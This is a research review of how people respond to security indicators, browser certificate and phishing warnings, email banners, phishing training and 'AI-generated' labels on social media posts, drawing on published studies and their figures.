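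The safety figures support less than they seem to. Taken at face value, they mean that seeing an EV name multiplied the odds that a site was honest by about 17 (7 / 0.4), but not seeing one multiplied the odds that it was fake by only 1.07 (99.6 / 93), because most honest sites had no EV certificate either. A missing name was useful only to someone who remembered that the site normally had one. Phishers may also have avoided EV certificates because they had little reason to pay for them if customers would type a password without seeing the company's name.

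The industry's point about training is harder to dismiss, because nobody tested what years of consistent design and teaching might have achieved. Chromium also concedes that no single study proves the company name display useless or beyond repair. But the bank had repeatedly given customers instructions about the security picture, and most of those in the 2007 study ignored its absence. Thompson and colleagues recommend that browsers focus on active warnings instead, for example when an address looks suspiciously like a popular site's.

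### Why people seldom react to something missing

When a signal is missing, nothing on the screen prompts people to look for it. The page itself still looks right, and people in Google's surveys mostly said they trusted it because they knew the brand or the layout looked normal.

The PKI Consortium offers the seat belt as a counterexample, because most people feel uncomfortable in a moving car without one. It attributes this to seat belts being consistent, ubiquitous and obvious. EV names had none of these qualities. Drivers also fasten their belts on every trip, whereas customers could log in for years without ever acting on the company name.

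Even people who notice that their picture is missing may log in, because there is usually an innocent explanation. Some people in the phone study did this. One wrote, "I thought it was a temporary bug," and another compared it to the faults that sometimes occur in browsers. These were sensible guesses, since software breaks far more often than criminals attack any one login. An attacker can also supply the explanation, as the researchers did with their maintenance notices.

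A signal that is present can reassure people immediately. Kelley and Bertenthal found that people searched less on fake sites with security indicators, especially when the browser showed an EV name. A false signal may therefore make people less careful, even those who would not react to a missing one.

The bank customers had better reasons to notice a missing security picture than most people have to notice a missing Content Credentials icon on a news photograph. They had chosen the picture themselves, it always appeared in the same place, and their bank had told them exactly what to do if it was missing. Someone scrolling past a photograph without the icon has usually received no such instructions, and has seen thousands of genuine photographs without one.

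## Certificate warnings and habituation

When a browser finds a problem with a site's certificate, it stops loading the page and fills the window with a warning. In the 2007 bank study, a warning like this stopped nearly half of the people who saw it, but hardly anyone stopped because of the missing security picture. Researchers later counted responses to millions of full-page warnings during ordinary browsing. The clickthrough rate, the share of warnings that people override, ranged from 7% to 70% depending on the browser and the danger being warned about.

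### What sets off the warning

A browser opening a page over HTTPS checks that a trusted issuer signed the site's certificate, that the certificate covers the right domain name, and that it hasn't expired. If a check fails, an attacker on the network may be impersonating the site. People in Syria saw such warnings when the country's telecom ministry allegedly attacked Facebook users, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, recount. (SSL is an older name for the encryption behind HTTPS.)

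Certificate warnings are more often caused by mistakes than by attacks. A site's owner may have forgotten to renew the certificate, or an office may have signed its own for an internal page. A wireless network's login screen can also trigger a warning. The browser usually can't distinguish these cases from an attack, so it warns about all of them. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* cites earlier research in which 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered a false warning.

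Browsers show similar full-page warnings for sites on Google's list of known phishing and malware sites. Those warnings are almost always right.

### "Crying Wolf"

In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) asked 100 people to look up information online and showed them certificate warnings as they did so. On their bank's website, 90% of people using Internet Explorer 7 or Firefox 2 clicked through the warning, as did 55% of those using Firefox 3, which had a more complicated warning. On a university library's website, 100% clicked through in Internet Explorer 7, 95% in Firefox 2 and 60% in Firefox 3. Some people found the Firefox 3 warning so hard to get past that they asked to switch browsers.

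The small difference between the bank and the library is discouraging, because a warning on a bank's website deserves more attention. A bank account is worth more to a thief, and a bank is less likely to neglect its certificate. Yet some participants believed that attacks were less likely on bank websites. In a separate survey of 409 people, one respondent wrote, "I use a Mac so nothing bad would happen", and fewer than half could explain a certificate warning accurately.

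The laboratory setting probably made people look more careless about warnings than they were. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, 80% of Firefox users clicked through the warning on their bank's website, but more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them, either because they felt safe in a university study or because they wanted to finish the task.

### Twenty-five million warnings

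Akhawe and Felt studied browser warnings outside the laboratory, using data that Chrome and Firefox users had agreed to send to the browser makers. In the spring and early summer of 2013, they recorded responses to 25,405,944 warnings that users could override.

| Warning | Overridden in Firefox | Overridden in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Faulty certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

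Across three kinds of warning in two browsers, people heeded most warnings in five of the six cases, far more than earlier studies had suggested. In both browsers, they were much more likely to override certificate warnings, which were often false alarms, than the other two kinds, which almost never were. The Firefox certificate figure is the least reliable because it comes from about 11,000 warnings shown to users of pre-release versions.

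Chrome users overrode certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users. The number of clicks required to continue, one in Chrome and three in Firefox, probably had little to do with the difference, because people also overrode Chrome's malware and phishing warnings more often, even though those took more clicks than Firefox's. Chrome may have attracted users who were more willing to take risks, but that should have produced a similar gap for malware and phishing warnings, where the browsers were much closer.

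Part of the gap between the browsers came from which warnings were counted. Chrome didn't let anyone override certificate warnings on certain important sites, such as PayPal, and Akhawe and Felt left those warnings out. Firefox allowed overrides on those sites, so its figures included these warnings, and people were presumably more careful there. They estimate that this difference could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

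Firefox also saved a user's decision to continue past a warning, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Suppose a woman turns back from one faulty site but continues to a second one nine times. Firefox shows her two warnings and she overrides one, a rate of 50%. Chrome shows her ten and she overrides nine, a rate of 90%, although her behavior is the same.

### Redesigning Chrome's warning

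Firefox's warning also looked different from Chrome's. In August 2013, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested the effect of this by showing some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*). They recorded 130,754 responses across seven versions of the warning. People overrode 67.9% of the standard Chrome warnings and 56.1% of the Firefox copies. The copy lacked Firefox's last confirmation box, which the researchers thought might have lowered the rate by another 8 percentage points. They concluded that design explained between a third and half of the gap between the browsers.

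They had more difficulty identifying which part of the design was responsible. Adding a drawing of a staring policeman to Chrome's warning had no useful effect, and a drawing of a criminal lowered the clickthrough rate by only 1.4 percentage points. Neither removing the human figure from the copy of Firefox's warning nor restyling it to look like a Google product made a difference. Requiring an extra click deterred hardly anyone, since 98% of people who took the first step past the warning also took the second. The remaining possible explanations were the wording, the layout and the choice of default button.

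In the summer of 2014, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested the wording of the warning separately from the rest of its design. They removed all mention of certificates from the text and warned that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit card numbers. In the new layout, they made the button for leaving bright blue and hid the link for continuing until the user clicked "Advanced".

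| Text | Layout | People who turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone raised the share of users who turned back by about one percentage point, and the grey layout raised it by another 26. Google released the grey version that August, and the share among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty doesn't explain the improvement.

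People understood the new warning only slightly better. In one survey question, respondents chose whether ignoring it while checking email might let a hacker read the email or might give their computer malware. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose the hacker, compared with 37.7% for the old text. Guessing would have scored 50%. Only 18% chose their bank statements alone when asked what a hacker might see if they ignored the warning on a bank's website. Most chose a list that also included their friends' photos and the documents on their own computer.

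The redesign therefore changed what people did without teaching them much about the danger. It worked because the designers knew which choice was safer and could make it the easier one. Some people may have turned back because they couldn't find the hidden link, although the researchers saw no complaints about this in Chrome's help centre. The researchers also couldn't tell which warnings were caused by real attacks. If most were false alarms, most of the extra people who turned back gave up on harmless pages.

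If a warning is made harder to override, someone who badly wants to see the page may open it in another browser. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) lists preventing this as one of two business goals for a later redesign of Firefox's warning.

### How quickly people tune out

Researchers have often blamed habituation when people ignore warnings. In the usual account, the brain forms a model of what it has seen and automatically compares new things with it. If they match, the person pays less attention. If the warning doesn't appear for a while, the model fades and some of the response returns.

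For a long time, the evidence that people habituate to warnings was mostly indirect. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reviewed eleven earlier studies and found that seven, including *Crying Wolf* and the 2007 bank study, had only inferred habituation from people's behavior. In one study that did measure it, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

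In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured the response more directly by scanning people's brains as they viewed warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and continued to fall. It fell more slowly with "polymorphic" warnings, which kept changing their appearance.

*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) extended this work to a five-day week, using a brain scanner and an eye tracker at the same time. People's attention recovered at least partly overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline. Warnings that changed kept their advantage for all five days.

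The changes were simple. A warning might gain a symbol or a red background, or it might jiggle or grow as it appeared. The researchers had tried twelve variations and chosen the four that best held people's attention in the scanner.

Because lower brain activity doesn't prove that people behave less safely, Vance and colleagues ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw warnings about app permissions as they installed apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much slower for those whose warnings changed in appearance. According to the BYU Marriott School of Business's *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary from the researchers' own university, changing the warnings' appearance led people to heed them "20 percent more of the time".

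This decline seems to conflict with the results from Chrome, where the share of people who turned back barely changed in the months after the redesign. The difference is probably that most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, which gave them plenty of time to recover from any habituation.

### Habituation to one message can spread to another

People can also ignore a new warning if it resembles something they see constantly. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues paid 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. Half had to dismiss a small notice about their score after each of the first 14 pictures, and then a different message appeared. The other half saw that message after their first picture, before any notices.

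A request for the user's location looked much like the score notice. Based on the odds in the paper, about 25% of people accepted the request when it came first and about 46% when it came after the notices. A request to install a browser add-on looked somewhat similar, and its acceptance rose from about 25% to 39%, though that increase could be due to chance. Acceptance did not increase for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet that could run code.

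Tiredness doesn't seem to be the cause, because people dismissed a picture of a yellow duck no faster after 14 notices than at the start. But the four messages also contained different requests, and only about 3% of people agreed to save the program in either position, so the messages' appearance may not be the only reason the results differed. The task also put people under time pressure and showed them many notices within a few minutes.

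### The reasons people give

Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018), in *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had just heeded or ignored a real warning. Their reasons varied with the situation. The researchers found no single dominant problem, such as habituation, and concluded that designers would have to fix many smaller misunderstandings.

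Knowing a site can seem like a good reason to override a warning about it. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues examined almost 3.9 million malware warnings in Chrome. People overrode 25.4% of the warnings for sites they had visited before and 13.1% of those for new sites. In a survey, people said that a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. They didn't seem to realise that attackers can break into reputable sites.

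Other information can make people more likely to follow warnings. In February 2013, an attack on an advertising network set off malware warnings on YouTube and ABC News. News outlets advised people to heed them, and Chrome's clickthrough rate for malware warnings fell from 15% to 8%. The drop suggests that people still noticed the warnings, because news coverage would have made little difference otherwise.

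Self-reports can't rule out habituation, however. In the 2013 data, 47% of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds. Some may have recognised a harmless fault on a familiar site, but others may have clicked automatically and thought of a reason only when surveyed. Akhawe and Felt noticed that people clicked fastest through the most common type of certificate error, and took this as a sign of fatigue. People could equally have clicked quickly because they had learned from experience that this error was usually harmless.

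### When ignoring a warning makes sense

Even a very accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. In a hypothetical example, a browser's users make ten million connections, one of which is under attack. The browser detects every attack but wrongly flags one harmless connection in a thousand, so it shows about 10,000 false warnings and one true one.

Suppose that abandoning a page costs a user $1 in time and annoyance, while continuing during an attack costs $500. Overriding a warning then costs her an average of 5 cents ($500 / 10,000), and heeding it costs almost $1. She is right to override it unless the chance of an attack exceeds 1 in 501.

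If website owners then fix 99% of the faulty certificates, the number of false warnings for each true one will fall from 10,000 to 100. Overriding a warning will then cost the user an average of $4.95 and heeding it 99 cents, so she should turn back, even though the warning is the same and she understands it no better than before. For a dissident who could go to prison if the police read his messages, heeding might have been right all along. If he valued that loss at $1 million, overriding would cost him an average of $100 even with 10,000 false warnings for each true one.

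Few users know these numbers. They learn from what happens when they click through a warning, which is almost always nothing. Even a real attack may have no visible effect, because someone who reads a message in transit has no reason to reveal it. Users can therefore keep a habit that is sensible on average but does serious harm during an attack. Weinberger and Felt add in *A Week to Remember* that repeating a warning that a user believes is false damages trust in the browser without improving security.

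### What carries over to AI labels

None of these experiments tested AI labels, and some of their findings transfer better than others.

The findings on frequency probably apply to AI labels. Someone watching short videos may see more AI labels in an evening than certificate warnings in a year. That frequency is much closer to the habituation experiments than to ordinary use of Chrome, and a night's rest would only partly restore attention. People who see an AI label for the first time in an experiment may therefore respond more strongly than people who have been seeing such labels for months.

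The argument about false alarms applies even if every label is correct. A person who sees 50 accurate labels a day and thinks about each for five seconds spends about 25 hours a year on them. If nearly all the videos are harmless, like the one of the raccoon eating a sandwich, ignoring the labels is a reasonable way to save time. But she will probably also ignore the label on a video that could cost her money.

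The success of full-page warnings is less relevant to AI labels, which don't interrupt anyone. In phishing tests, passive notices protected far fewer people than warnings that interrupted them. Chrome's designers could also make turning back easy because it was nearly always the safer option. A platform could do something similar when a video asks viewers to send money, but most AI content has no equivalent safe choice.

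Changing a label's appearance might keep people's attention for longer, but it would make the label harder to learn. It would also help forgers, because a viewer who expects the official mark to vary can't easily spot a fake.

The more promising idea is to keep serious warnings visually distinct from routine labels. Chrome's designers reserved red backgrounds for malware and phishing warnings, partly so that the less reliable certificate warnings wouldn't make users trust those warnings less. Platforms could likewise use a small label for ordinary AI content and a full-screen warning for suspected fraud. Provenance signals don't reveal fraud, so platforms would need other evidence as well to decide when to show the full-screen warning.

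## Phishing indicators, email banners and training

Phishing succeeds when a message or page looks right, and a warning has to overcome that impression. For *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst showed 22 university students and staff 19 websites, 12 of them fake, and asked which were genuine.

The most convincing fake was a copy of the Bank of the West site at bankofthevvest.com, with two v's instead of a w. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants, including a customer of the bank who had expert knowledge of security. Participants liked its animated bear, and one took it as proof that the site was real "because that would take a lot of effort to copy", although a phisher can easily copy a whole page, including the animation. 77% of participants rejected a genuine E*Trade page for mobile users, which had no graphics and used another company's domain.

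Five people judged the sites only by what was on the page, never looked at the address bar, and got the five lowest scores. Some of the people who noticed the browser's padlock trusted it less than padlocks drawn on the page, where anyone can place one.

These participants knew that some of the sites were fake, so they were probably more careful than they would have been at home. They still caught only 53% of the 12 fakes on average. Alsharnouby and colleagues found the same rate nine years later with different people and fakes.

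### Toolbars, boxes and full-page warnings

Security toolbars, an early defense against phishing, were browser add-ons that displayed information about each site at the edge of the window. Wu, Miller and Garfinkel tested some of them in 2006, and Dhamija and colleagues report that people using them still gave information to fake sites 34% of the time. *You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) reports that many people didn't notice the toolbars, while others saw them but didn't believe them because the sites looked trustworthy.

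Egelman and colleagues tested whether interrupting people would work better. They recruited 60 people in Pittsburgh for what they called a study of online shopping. Each person used their own card to buy paper clips on Amazon and something from a cheap electronics shop on eBay. After each purchase, the researchers sent them a fake email saying the order would be cancelled unless they clicked a link. The link led to a fake login page, which set off the browser's phishing warning.

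Firefox 2 dimmed the page and put a warning on top of it. Internet Explorer 7 had a full-page warning for confirmed phishing sites and a small pop-up box for suspicious ones. The box made no recommendation, and people could only close it.

| Warning | People | Clicked a fake link | Entered personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, over the page | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, full page | 20 | 19 | 9 |
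| Internet Explorer, small box | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The groups were small, and the researchers sorted people by the browser they already used, so the Firefox users may have differed from the others in other ways. But such differences seem unlikely to explain a gap between none of 20 and nine of ten.

The small box failed partly because it could take five seconds to appear, and if someone had started typing by then, the next keystroke closed it. Six of the ten people missed at least one warning this way, and two of them never saw one.

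Internet Explorer's full-page warning had a different weakness. It looked like the browser's certificate warning, and half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. People who recognised a warning were less likely to read it and more likely to ignore it, which is consistent with research on habituation.

The warnings protected some people who didn't understand what was happening. Two of them closed the full-page warning, went back to the email and clicked the link again four or five times before deciding that the website wasn't working. About a third of those who heeded a warning thought their orders would now be cancelled, because they still believed the emails came from Amazon or eBay.

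### Warnings on suspicious emails

An email program can warn people before they click. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) tested such warnings at a company with more than 56,000 employees, including office staff, shop workers and delivery teams. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. These employees knew that the company sometimes ran such exercises but not that they were part of an experiment.

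A third of the participants saw no warning. Another third saw a short notice at the top of each fake email saying that it looked suspicious, and the rest saw a longer notice that also gave reasons, such as a link that didn't lead where it appeared to. The company recorded clicks and "dangerous actions", which meant submitting a password or letting an attachment run code. Each group received about 39,300 emails.

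| Warning | Clicks | Dangerous actions | Dangerous actions per 100 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 2,994 | 7.6 |
| Short | 1,427 | 998 | 2.5 |
| Detailed | 1,289 | 893 | 2.3 |

The short warning cut dangerous actions by two thirds. Adding reasons made no significant difference, much as rewording Chrome's certificate warning had done little by itself.

This is an impressive result for a passive notice, which people could simply ignore. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The company put these warnings only on its own simulated phishing emails, so each employee saw at most eight in 15 months, and all were correct. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have learned to associate the warning with certain danger, or with a training exercise. In ordinary use, a filter blocks the clearest phishing emails and adds warnings to the doubtful ones, many of which are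 harmless. The warning would probably become somewhat less effective as people discovered this.

Many organizations also put a banner on every email from an outside sender. Lain and colleagues didn't test this kind of banner, and their result is a poor guide to it because outside email is so common. An employee who receives 40 outside emails a day gets 800 over 20 working days. If one of those is a phishing attempt, the other 799 carry the same banner. The banner is more useful when it contradicts the message, for example when an email supposedly from the chief executive is marked as external. But the employee has to notice the contradiction herself, after seeing the same banner on hundreds of harmless emails.

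### When a few people notice

The company also gave about 21,000 employees, including everyone in the experiment, a button for reporting suspicious emails. Participants reported only about 9% of the simulated phishing emails. Even a low reporting rate can protect other employees, because a single report can alert the IT department, which can then remove the same email from everyone else's inbox.

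Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, and the first report would very probably arrive within five minutes. Reports of real attacks might take a little longer, because two thirds of the simulated emails carried a warning that may have prompted some of the reports.

Employees kept reporting suspicious emails throughout the 15 months. About 68% of their reports were correct, or 79% if reports of spam also count as correct. Software sorted the reports first and left the IT department about one and a half emails a day to check by hand. In the last five months, employees reported real phishing emails 918 times. A search for similar messages linked these reports to 252 large campaigns totalling 28,830 emails.

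A provenance signal could work the same way. If 5% of viewers examined a suspicious video and reported it, a platform could use their reports to protect the other 95%. The signal would then only need to be useful to a small number of attentive people, which is much easier than getting everyone to notice it.

### Does training help?

Companies often combine simulated phishing with "embedded training". An employee who falls for a fake email immediately lands on a page that explains the trick and how to spot the next one. In Lain and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants got such a page. They went on to perform 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 for the half without training.

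A specialist company had designed the page according to accepted guidelines, but nobody had to read it. When the researchers later surveyed employees, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. A possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that the training left people overconfident, but only 151 of the 1,000 people invited to take the survey completed it.

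A second large experiment found a small benefit instead. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing emails that UC San Diego Health sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. Each employee was randomly assigned to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw only an error message after clicking. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

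The content of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of people clicked on a message about a suspended Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Training made almost no difference to how many people fell for the vacation email, which fooled 31.0% of the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% of each trained group.

The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the training. Depending on the type of page, they closed it immediately in 37% to 51% of cases. More than three quarters of visits lasted less than a minute, and people completed the material only 24% of the time. Completion rates were about the same for first and later visits, so fatigue doesn't seem to be the reason.

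The average also understates how much the training page helped those who saw it, because it includes employees in the trained groups who had never clicked on a fake email and so had never received embedded training. The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth, so from the second month on, an average of roughly 30% of the people receiving each email had clicked before. If the entire benefit came from that 30%, training prevented five or six clicks for every hundred emails they received. By this rough estimate, the training looks modestly useful rather than nearly worthless, though an attacker could still cancel the gain by writing a better email.

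UC San Diego Health also requires its staff to take a security course every year. People who had just taken the course were about as likely to click as those who had taken it many months earlier.

### The case for training

Ho and colleagues found a larger benefit among people who finished an interactive exercise, which asked them questions about an example email. Their odds of clicking on a later fake were 19% lower than those of people who had received an interactive exercise but hadn't completed one. This could be because careful people both finish exercises and avoid phishing. But people who finished a static page did no better than those who didn't, which the researchers take as some evidence that the exercise itself taught people something.

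That argument is only partly convincing. People had to answer every question to complete the interactive exercise, but only had to click a button to complete the static page. Those who completed the exercise may therefore have been more conscientious to begin with.

A 2017 field experiment by Jensen and colleagues, summarised in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), provides better evidence. It tested 355 university students, faculty and staff. Some received mindfulness training, which teaches people to pause and think about a message's request. The rest received either more training in rules for spotting phishing or no further training. Ten days later, they were sent a simulated phishing email requesting their university login details, and the mindfulness group was less likely to fall for it than either of the other groups.

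Ten days is a short time, however. In studies that Ho and colleagues review, people did better on security quizzes right after training but lost the improvement within four or five months, and in one case within a month. Earlier field studies reported that people clicked less as training went on, but some had no untrained group for comparison. Without one, a company could appear to improve by sending less convincing fakes later in the year, since click rates ranged from 2% to 31% depending on the email.

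Lain and several colleagues ran a smaller follow-up in 2024. According to Ho and colleagues, it found that embedded training led to small improvements, but so did emails that only warned people of consequences if they failed again. Most of the improvement may come from being reminded that phishing exists, which would also explain why people could benefit from a page they looked at for only a few seconds.

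### Warning people as they act

If reminders help, they probably help most just before someone takes a risk. *Design and Field Evaluation of PassSec*, by Volkamer, Renaud and colleagues, describes a Firefox add-on built on this idea. The add-on deals with unencrypted pages, not fake sites.

When a page loads, PassSec colours an unsafe password field red and adds a yellow warning icon. If the user selects the field, a message beside it says that entering a password there is insecure and that someone could use it to get at her personal data. The message also includes a button that switches to the encrypted version of the page, if there is one. On a safe page, the field has a green border and a padlock.

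Because of this timing, people who only want to read the page never see the message, so it interrupts them less often and they have less reason to get used to ignoring it. It also appears where the user is already looking, before she has typed anything. Internet Explorer's small box, by contrast, appeared whether or not people meant to log in, and often only once they were already typing.

PassSec also gives people a safe way to do what they came to do, such as checking email or paying a bill. When a warning offers no option but to leave, people have to give up on the task to follow it.

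Volkamer and colleagues recorded people's logins for three or four weeks with the PassSec add-on's messages switched off, then for two weeks with them on. Among the 31 people who finished the study, logins on unsafe pages fell significantly. The study had no control group, and 14 of the 31 had some background in IT. Once someone had chosen the encrypted version of a page, PassSec also opened that version automatically from then on. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this automatic switching, which is a good outcome but doesn't show that people stayed alert.

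For a deceptive video, the equivalent moment is when a viewer is about to share it or send money because of it. An AI label usually appears earlier, while she is watching. If the video persuades her to send money, she will probably do so in a banking app, where she can no longer see the label.

### "Look for the label"

Media literacy advice to "look for the label" resembles the old advice to look for the padlock. To follow it, people must remember to check for a small sign while their attention is on the content itself. Phishing training at UC San Diego Health suggests that few people will study such advice closely. Employees there saw a training page seconds after making the mistake it explained, yet for each type of page at least half of the visits lasted ten seconds or less. People are even less likely to pay attention to a public awareness campaign, which reaches them at random moments.

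The advice could also backfire. Egelman and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Jackson and colleagues in which people who had read a help file about browser warnings became less suspicious of fake sites that didn't trigger one. Teaching people to look for AI labels could strengthen the implied truth effect in the same way.

Advice about what to do may work better than advice about what to look for. One man in Dhamija and colleagues' experiment judged 18 of the 19 sites correctly. Ever since a family member had fallen for a PayPal scam, he had checked sites by typing their address into a second window and comparing the two pages. Someone who gets a video call from a relative asking for money can similarly hang up and dial the relative's usual number. This takes more effort than glancing at a label, so people will do it only when the stakes seem high, but it doesn't depend on the video being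 labelled.

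## AI labels on social media posts

An "AI-generated" label makes people believe a misleading picture somewhat less, provided they see the label. In the experiment that tested this most fully, the labels also made people doubt true claims illustrated with AI pictures and believe more of the false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. Most of the evidence comes from online surveys that show little besides the post and its label, while a real feed has far more to distract people.

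### Who notices the label

Ide, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Signals of Provenance*, asked 15 sighted and 13 blind or low-vision people to share their screens while they looked at AI-generated posts on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Without prompting, five of the sighted participants noticed a one-line label like TikTok's. Only one found YouTube's notice, which was in a part of the description that viewers had to expand. Eight sighted participants used the description, eight used a visible watermark and six looked for hints in the comments. All the participants had just talked to a researcher about AI-generated media, so they were probably more alert than someone scrolling at home.

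None of the blind or low-vision participants noticed the one-line label or the visible watermarks. Screen readers didn't read out text embedded in a video, and their speech competed with the video's audio. Instagram's automatic descriptions covered what a picture showed but left out that AI had made it.

Sighted people can miss a label even without other posts to distract them. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each respondent a single post, usually with a small banner under the picture, and some people said they hadn't noticed the banner at first. The browser version of Instagram doesn't display AI labels at all, according to *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025).

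Laboratory studies can measure how a label affects people once they are looking at it, which is a different question. In October 2026, *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reported on 30 people who viewed faces labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", or with no label. Their eyes stopped more often on the labelled faces, but each stop was shorter and total viewing time didn't increase. Scalp electrodes also recorded a stronger early brain response to labelled faces, of a kind that researchers associate with noticing something unexpected. A later response, associated with re-evaluating something already seen, was stronger for wrongly labelled faces than for unlabelled ones.

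In that second result, participants had some basis for doubting the "Made by a human" label, because the researchers had deliberately chosen AI faces that an online sample largely agreed looked artificial. A more realistic face would give them no such basis, so the result may not mean that people can catch wrong labels in general. Participants also had little to do except look at a face and its label, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would notice the label in a feed.

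People who miss the label can't reliably recognize AI-generated content by looking at it. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies that compared how people look at AI-generated and other material, and found that realistic synthetic media remained hard to identify even when people inspected it closely.

### What people take the label to mean

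People generally understand correctly that "AI-generated" describes how something was made. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) summarises early research by Epstein and colleagues (2023), in which people associated the term with AI content but took "manipulated" and "deepfake" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. Gamage and colleagues (2025) later compared ten label designs. All ten convinced people that AI had generated or edited the content, but people's trust in the label depended on its design.

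Platforms have reasons to prefer vaguer wording. Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" after users complained that their pictures had been wrongly flagged. In Instagram's phone app, "AI info" alternated with the post's location in the same spot. One participant in Ide and colleagues' study said that if they glanced there and saw "New York", they wouldn't look again because they would think they had already read it. Another participant thought YouTube's phrase "altered or synthetic content" suggested that someone had edited the video, though not necessarily with AI, and a third called the phrase "legalese".

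A more serious misunderstanding is to think the label shows whether the post is true. On average, Wittenberg and colleagues' respondents rated every label, including "AI-generated", as at least somewhat helpful for judging whether a post was true. Half of the 18 people in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups said an AI label would make them view an image's content more negatively.

Altay and Gilardi (2024) had already found this pattern in an older experiment on news headlines, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. The AI label lowered perceived accuracy by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false, while a "false" label lowered it by 9.33 points. Altay and Gilardi attribute the AI label's effect to readers assuming that AI had done all the work.

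### Labels on true and false claims

An experiment that labels only false posts can't show whether labels improve people's judgement or just make them more doubtful in general. Höltervennhoff and colleagues therefore varied both whether the picture was AI-generated and whether the claim was true. In April 2025 they asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge 24 posts each, six for each combination. They took the posts mainly from fact-checking sites and rewrote some captions to pair AI-generated pictures with true claims.

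Each person was randomly assigned to one of three groups. One group saw no labels. Another saw an "AI-generated" label on every AI picture and on nothing else. In the last group, a third of the posts were labeled incorrectly, so some AI pictures had no label and some photographs had one. For each post, people answered a yes-or-no question about its claim, such as "Did a migrant mob storm a hospital in Birmingham, England?"

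People correctly rejected 84.9% of the false claims with AI pictures when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. For all four kinds of post, the table gives rough estimates of how many percentage points more or fewer correct answers a typical participant who saw labels gave than one who saw none. The estimates come from the odds ratios in the paper's statistical model, which were rounded for publication, and this could shift each estimate by a point or two.

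| Picture | Claim | Example | Both groups with labels | Group with accurate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | A mob storms a hospital | +3 | +5 |
| AI-generated | True | Lady Gaga will appear in *Wednesday* | −5 | −8 |
| Photograph | False | An unknown species at Chernobyl | −3 | −4 |
| Photograph | True | An attempt to save ballots from arson | +1 | +2 |

When the researchers compared both groups with the people who saw no labels, the first three differences were statistically significant, but the fourth could easily be due to chance.

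People seem to have taken a label to mean that a claim was false, and no label to mean that it was true. This is overreliance, which means trusting a signal to settle a question it gives no information about. If the labels had instead prompted people to think harder about each claim, they should have judged more true claims correctly too. Accurate labels made the problem worse for true claims with AI pictures, since people had more labels to misread.

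Discernment fell slightly, from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them, on a scale where zero means that people can't tell true from false at all. The difference only just reached significance (p = 0.046). Someone equally willing to answer yes and no would get about 59% of answers right at the first score and 58% at the second, so labels barely changed the number of mistakes, though they did change which mistakes people made.

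About three quarters of participants still wanted to see the labels on real platforms, and 58% thought the labels had influenced their decisions at least somewhat. But they didn't trust the labels completely. Even in the group whose labels were always right, 67% said they had noticed AI pictures without a label.

Several features of the experiment make its results harder to apply to ordinary scrolling. The researchers had told everyone to look for false claims, and participants rejected most of the true claims even without labels. True claims with realistic AI pictures made up a quarter of the posts, but news organizations seldom illustrate stories that way, so the largest harm in the table may be uncommon in practice.

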